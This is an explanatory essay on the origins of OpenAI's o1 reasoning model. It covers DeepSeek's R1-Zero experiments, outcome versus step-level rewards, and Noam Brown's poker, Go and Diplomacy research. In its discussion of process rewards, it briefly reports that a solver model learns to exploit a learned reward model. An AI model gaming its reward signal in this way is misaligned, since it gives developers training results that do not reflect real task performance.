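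R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, slightly above the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for o1. Its responses grew longer, and it began to reconsider its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when reconsidering. This behavior closely resembles the backtracking that Lightman described.

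DeepSeek also tried process rewards and abandoned them, for three reasons. Defining a single step in general reasoning is hard, and so is judging whether an intermediate step is correct. The solver also learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more compute. DeepSeek found step-level verifiers useful for ranking finished responses or guiding a search, but not useful enough to justify the extra compute in large-scale RL. Ranking finished attempts is also the only use of a learned scorer that OpenAI has documented for o1.

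AlphaZero-style tree search also failed. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, and DeepSeek struggled to train a value model good enough to guide the search. The company cautioned that its failures did not show that either approach could not produce a good reasoning model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off between outcome rewards, which are easy to scale but don't identify the step that went wrong, and process rewards, which give denser feedback but are harder to collect and easier to exploit if designers specify them badly.

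R1-Zero shows that rewards for final answers can be enough to produce scores and backtracking like o1's, but OpenAI may have reached similar results in a different way.

DeepSeek's result may also not be fully independent of OpenAI's work. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, though he gave no details. If the pre-training data included text written by a reasoning model, RL might only have brought out patterns the model had already learned from that text.

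DeepSeek tested this possibility with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, the month before o1-preview. After RL it scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. The 22.3% is far below o1's score, but the improvement can't have come from copying o1's reasoning.

### Step-level rewards in o1

Lightman, Cobbe, Schulman and Leike do not appear to have said publicly whether OpenAI rewarded individual steps when it trained o1. That leaves indirect evidence and one remark by Sutskever.

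OpenAI refused to train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought. That still leaves room for rewarding correct steps, but OpenAI's reason, that it wanted the model to express its thoughts "in unaltered form", is harder to reconcile with human step labels. The labellers in 2023 marked down steps they found unreasonable as well as steps that were wrong, and Lightman and colleagues saw a safety advantage in rewarding reasoning that people endorse. Training o1 on such labels would have pushed its chain of thought towards what people approve of, which is close to what OpenAI said it wanted to avoid.

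Automatic step labels would raise this problem less directly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, which was public before o1. It stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and scores the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts that continue from "17 × 7 = 119" reach the known answer of 322, the step scores 0.75. The method needs only problems with checkable answers, which Kaiser described as the basis of training for reasoning models. So even if all of o1's feedback ultimately came from final answers, OpenAI could have used it to reward individual steps.

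Sutskever came closest to addressing the question in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 podcast interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. He described the simplest form of RL, in which the grade for the finished solution becomes the training signal for every step. "That's how o1, R1 ostensibly are done," he said. He contrasted this with a value function, which could show that the model was on the wrong track long before it finished, and said that value functions did not play a prominent role at the time.

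Sutskever co-wrote the 2023 paper and is a foundational contributor to o1, so his remark is the strongest evidence that o1's training did not reward individual steps. He also put o1 and R1 in the same category, which makes DeepSeek's results more relevant to OpenAI's method. But he had left OpenAI before o1 came out and spoke more than a year later. It is also unclear from the word "ostensibly" whether he was describing what he knew or repeating what outsiders generally believed.

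## Noam Brown's game-playing research and longer thinking time

The value functions that Sutskever contrasted with o1's training are standard in programs that play board games, where they estimate who is winning. Noam Brown wrote game-playing programs for years at Carnegie Mellon University and then at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2023. He became convinced through that work that a program plays far better when it has time to think before each move, and he wanted language models to have the same advantage.

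### Poker

Research groups used to enter their poker programs in a yearly competition. Brown writes in *RL for LLMs*, the slides for a 2026 lecture at Stanford, that it turned into a contest of scaling up models. In 2015 his group challenged four top professionals to 80,000 hands, with $120,000 in prize money. The group's program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds (the forced bet that sets the stakes) per 100 hands, or 7,280 big blinds in total.

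Claudico had computed nearly all of its strategy before the match. Its successor, Libratus, also planned during play. In 2017 it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, as Brown recounted in *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, a talk at Microsoft. He and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, reported in a *Science* paper that Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

Planning is harder in poker than in chess because the players can't see each other's cards. A player who bets only with strong hands reveals when they have one, so the best play with one hand depends on what the player would have done with all the other hands they could hold. Libratus started from a rough strategy for the whole game that treated similar situations as identical. When a hand reached the later betting rounds, the program calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand, constrained so that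 the opponent could not profit from the switch.

Libratus's search was practical because Texas hold'em has little hidden information. Brown said in a June 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that a player can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards. In Stratego, where each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, the number of possibilities is close to 40 factorial, and the poker methods stop working. Libratus's search therefore did not extend to all games with hidden information, let alone to mathematics or programming.

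The two matches are a poor measure of how much search helped, because Libratus was also better than Claudico in other ways. A fairer test compares the same program with and without search.

### Go and Hex

Brown's usual example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. A neural network picked out promising moves, and the program explored the positions that could follow. It estimated how good those positions were, used the estimates to re-evaluate the moves that led to them, and spent more time on the moves that looked best. In his 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, Brown said that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than the top human players if it had to move instantly.

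DeepMind's 2017 paper on a later version, AlphaGo Zero, directly compares the program's strength with and without search. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, and its neural network playing without search had a rating of 3,055. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 points below an opponent should win about one game in 200,000.

Andy Jones, whom the AI safety researcher Irpan (2024), in *late o1 thoughts*, describes as a hobbyist, measured how training and thinking time trade off in the board game Hex. To reach a given playing strength, a program with ten times as much training compute needed only a fifteenth of the test-time compute. As a formula, for a fixed strength:

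$$C_{\text{test}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-\log_{10} 15} \approx C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}$$

Here $C_{\text{train}}$ is the compute used in training and $C_{\text{test}}$ is the compute used during play. A developer who cuts training compute by a factor of ten can therefore make up for it with 15 times more compute during play. This can still be worthwhile because training uses far more compute than a single move. Irpan compared the choice to spending a million dollars more on training or one cent more each time someone uses the model. For a chatbot that answers 100 million questions, the extra cents also add up to a million dollars. Irpan also expected the trade-off to be several orders of magnitude worse outside games, where a program has no exact objective to search against.

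Brown told Latent Space that in his work on poker, Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi, thinking before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. He didn't break that range down by game. If language models could gain even a small part of that benefit, having them think longer would be much cheaper than building larger models.

### Cicero

Cicero, which Brown helped build at Meta, came closest to connecting this research with language models. Announced in late 2022, it played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then move their armies. Brown explained in *ISL Colloquium*, the abstract of a Stanford talk, that Cicero inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations with them, planned its moves, and then wrote messages to further the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored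 more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Cicero's builders had data from 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included dialogue, containing about 12.9 million messages in total. Course slides from Czech Technical University, which list these figures, describe Cicero as "NOT just one big LLM". A separate planning program chose the moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. The language model was small even for its time, with about 2.7 billion parameters according to the Latent Space hosts. Brown recalled that it occasionally denied having said something that the other player could still see in the chat.

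Before Cicero wrote a message, a planner separate from its language model searched over moves in Diplomacy. That planner would have been useless for an algebra problem. In o1, by contrast, one language model writes both the reasoning and the answer.

Only three of Cicero's authors appear in OpenAI's credits for o1: Brown as a foundational contributor, Alexander Wei as a core contributor and Adam Lerer as a contributor. By comparison, each of OpenAI's two verifier papers has at least half of its authors in those credits.

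### What Brown said before o1

The clearest record of Brown's views before o1 is Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, a podcast interview from February 2023, when he was still at Meta's AI research lab. He said that language model research put a big emphasis on scaling up training and model size, "but the inference cost is still fixed". By "inference cost" he meant test-time compute, and he called how to use more of it "a big open question". He added that the methods in poker and Go had always been fairly specific to their domains, and that a truly general method could unlock a lot of potential.

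Brown described o1's main selling point more than a year and a half before it came out. He did not propose a method or mention chain of thought or reinforcement learning in this passage, and he spoke of the general solution as something "somebody" might come up with.

When Brown joined OpenAI that July, he wrote on X that he would try to make the self-play and reasoning methods from his games research truly general. He wrote that answers might cost far more to produce, but that people might be willing to pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He made almost the same point to students in his 2026 Stanford lecture.

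In May 2024, four months before the release of o1-preview, Noam Brown gave a lecture at the University of Washington titled *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI* (Brown, 2024). In the abstract, he credits search and planning with a key role in AI's successes in poker, Go and Diplomacy, and says the talk will point to ways of improving machine learning models more broadly. Irpan noticed that the recording went online only in September, after o1's release, although most lectures in the series appeared within days. He repeated a guess that Brown or OpenAI had asked for the delay, and thought that if so, the talk was especially useful for understanding o1.

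The talk is weaker evidence about o1's origins than it looks. According to Brown's later account, OpenAI had known for about half a year by then that its approach worked, so he could have chosen examples from his past to fit a result he had already seen. The 2023 interview doesn't have this problem.

### Brown's account of how o1 came about

Since the release, Brown has told the story mainly in two interviews. The one with Latent Space covers the earliest events. In late 2021, while Brown was at Meta, he had a meal with Ilya Sutskever, who asked when he expected artificial general intelligence. Brown said it was quite far away because models would first need a very general way of reasoning, which he expected to take a long time to find. He said scaling alone might get there with "a quadrillion dollars", but nobody could afford that. Sutskever agreed that scaling wasn't enough, but thought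 finding what was missing might not be that hard.

Brown didn't know then that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it, using reinforcement learning. He says they had some success, and that their work didn't itself produce a reasoning model but later work built on it. After he joined, he read internal documents that Sutskever had written in 2021, 2022 and earlier, and was impressed by how clearly Sutskever had seen what was needed. One of the hosts mentioned a rumour that the early project was code-named GPT-Zero, which Brown didn't confirm.

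Brown's account is credible on this point because it gives the credit to others. It also agrees with McGrew and Parascandolo, who both date OpenAI's work on reasoning to 2021. OpenAI therefore had a reasoning project based on reinforcement learning well before it hired Brown, its best-known expert on game search. It had also already used test-time compute, though Cobbe and colleagues used it to generate many separate solutions rather than one longer one.

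Brown seems to have contributed by repeatedly pushing the team to give the model more time to think. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that in their early one-on-one meetings Brown always talked about the power of test-time compute. At several points in the project, Lightman said, Brown asked why they didn't let the model think for longer. They would try it, the model would improve, and Brown would look at them "kind of funny" because they hadn't done it before. Lightman was praising a colleague who was sitting beside him, but he was also admitting that the rest of the team had been slower to see the value of longer thinking time.

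In the same interview, Brown said the team wanted the model to backtrack, recognise its mistakes and try different approaches. They had many discussions about how to achieve this, and he and others tried a few things. Eventually they decided that "at least as a baseline" they should just have the model think for longer. A baseline is a simple method that researchers use as a comparison for more complex ones. The abilities they had been trying to design emerged from this baseline, and Brown called that the big moment for him.

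Brown didn't say how they got the model to think for longer. His description would fit a prompt, a larger token limit or more reinforcement learning (RL). His colleague Ilge Akkaya had said earlier in the interview that the team trained the o1 models with RL to be able to think, so the longer thinking probably came from training.

Brown told Latent Space that progress was in many ways gradual, with early signs of success followed by stronger ones, and that he became convinced around October or November 2023 that the signs were conclusive. That was three or four months after he joined OpenAI. A team could hardly have built a large RL system for language models from scratch in that time, so most of the groundwork was probably done before he arrived.

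Brown also says that many of his colleagues who worked on reasoning and RL had a different motive from his. They cared mainly about data efficiency, because they expected to run out of data before compute. This matches what Kaiser and Chen have said about their own motives. Brown agrees that the models use data more efficiently, but he thinks they are also equivalent to a huge increase in compute. He recalls a lot of debate about what the team was doing, and more about whether to take resources from other projects to scale it up. One colleague, who left for a rival lab before o1's release, later told him that they had thought OpenAI was overestimating the work's importance until they saw how people at the new lab reacted to o1.

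If Brown is right about the motive, o1 would have had chain of thought and RL without him, but OpenAI might have taken longer to notice that thinking time was worth scaling up for its own sake.

### What carried over from games

In his 2026 lecture, Brown moves from poker to Go, where one chart compares AlphaGo Zero with and without search. He then asks, "Is there a general way to scale inference compute in LLMs?" The next slides show Wei's chain-of-thought prompting, then the method of taking the most common of many answers, which stops improving before 100 samples, and then o1. In this telling, the question comes from games and the answer is chain of thought, which came from research on language models. Shurui Liu, who took notes on the lecture, wrote that reasoning models mirror the earlier poker and Go systems. In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu also lists search over reasoning traces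 as one way to scale test-time compute, but doesn't say that o1 uses it.

Brown has said that the search algorithms themselves were not general. He told Sequoia Capital that Monte Carlo tree search worked well for Go but doesn't work in a game like poker. He contrasted such methods with o1, whose way of thinking for longer applies to many domains.

Chain of thought also needs a capable underlying model, while search can work without one. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had no trained neural network and relied on fast search with a scoring function that people had largely designed. Brown told Latent Space that the o1 approach would have gained almost nothing on top of GPT-2, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. This helps explain why no one could use a 2017 lesson from poker until language models improved.

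Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself, does not seem to have carried over either. When Brown spoke at Stanford in autumn 2023, he was investigating it in language models, according to his biography. In 2025 he compared the development of language models to AlphaGo's, which had three stages: learning from human games, searching at test time, and self-play. He said language models had reached the second stage but not the third. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Mathematics has no such opponent, and Brown expected the same kind of self-play in mathematics to produce "really weird behavior".

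### Whether o1 runs an explicit search

Many outsiders assumed that o1 used search, partly because of who had built it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert listed the clues for this in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a late 2024 Interconnects article. They included talk that Brown was leading a team on search at OpenAI. Lambert had first concluded that o1 considered several possible next steps at test time and used a verifier to choose between them, but in the article he argued that it wrote one long chain of thought.

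The main obstacle to the view that o1 works without search was OpenAI's plot of accuracy against test-time compute, because making it seemed to require a way to control how much the model thinks. Lambert showed that OpenAI could have made such a plot without search by having the model answer each question many times, grouping the answers by how many tokens they used, and measuring the accuracy of each group. He also doubted that AlphaGo's method would suit language, since it isn't clear how a model could reliably produce one reasoning step at a time while branching off and checking each branch. Both arguments show that o1 could work without search, but Lambert had no inside information about whether it does.

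*o1 a technical primer*, an outsider's analysis from the same period, also concludes that o1 has no explicit search algorithm and describes its chain of thought as implicit search. The model tries an approach, detects that it fails and tries another, all within a single text. On this reading, o1 learned through reinforcement learning to do some of the searching that AlphaGo's programmers had written as a separate procedure.

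Brief statements from OpenAI's staff also suggest that o1 does not run a tree search. When the company announced o3 in December 2024, Nat McAleese, a core contributor to o1, wrote on X that o1 was "just" a language model trained with RL. Brown told Sequoia Capital that backtracking came from "such a clean, scalable approach," which would be an odd description of a tree search. He has also said that before reasoning models, engineers built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning, and that o1 and its successors made this unnecessary. OpenAI did pick among many sampled answers for some scores, but that selection took place outside the model.

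All of this concerns how o1 answers questions, so OpenAI could still have used search during training. One of Lambert's readers suggested that it might have explored many solutions to a problem and rewritten the results as a single chain of thought for the model to learn from. Brown's account makes this less likely, since he says the team did not have to design backtracking into the model. DeepSeek's failure with tree search also shows how hard the method is to apply to language. But neither McAleese nor Brown has explicitly ruled out the use of search during training.
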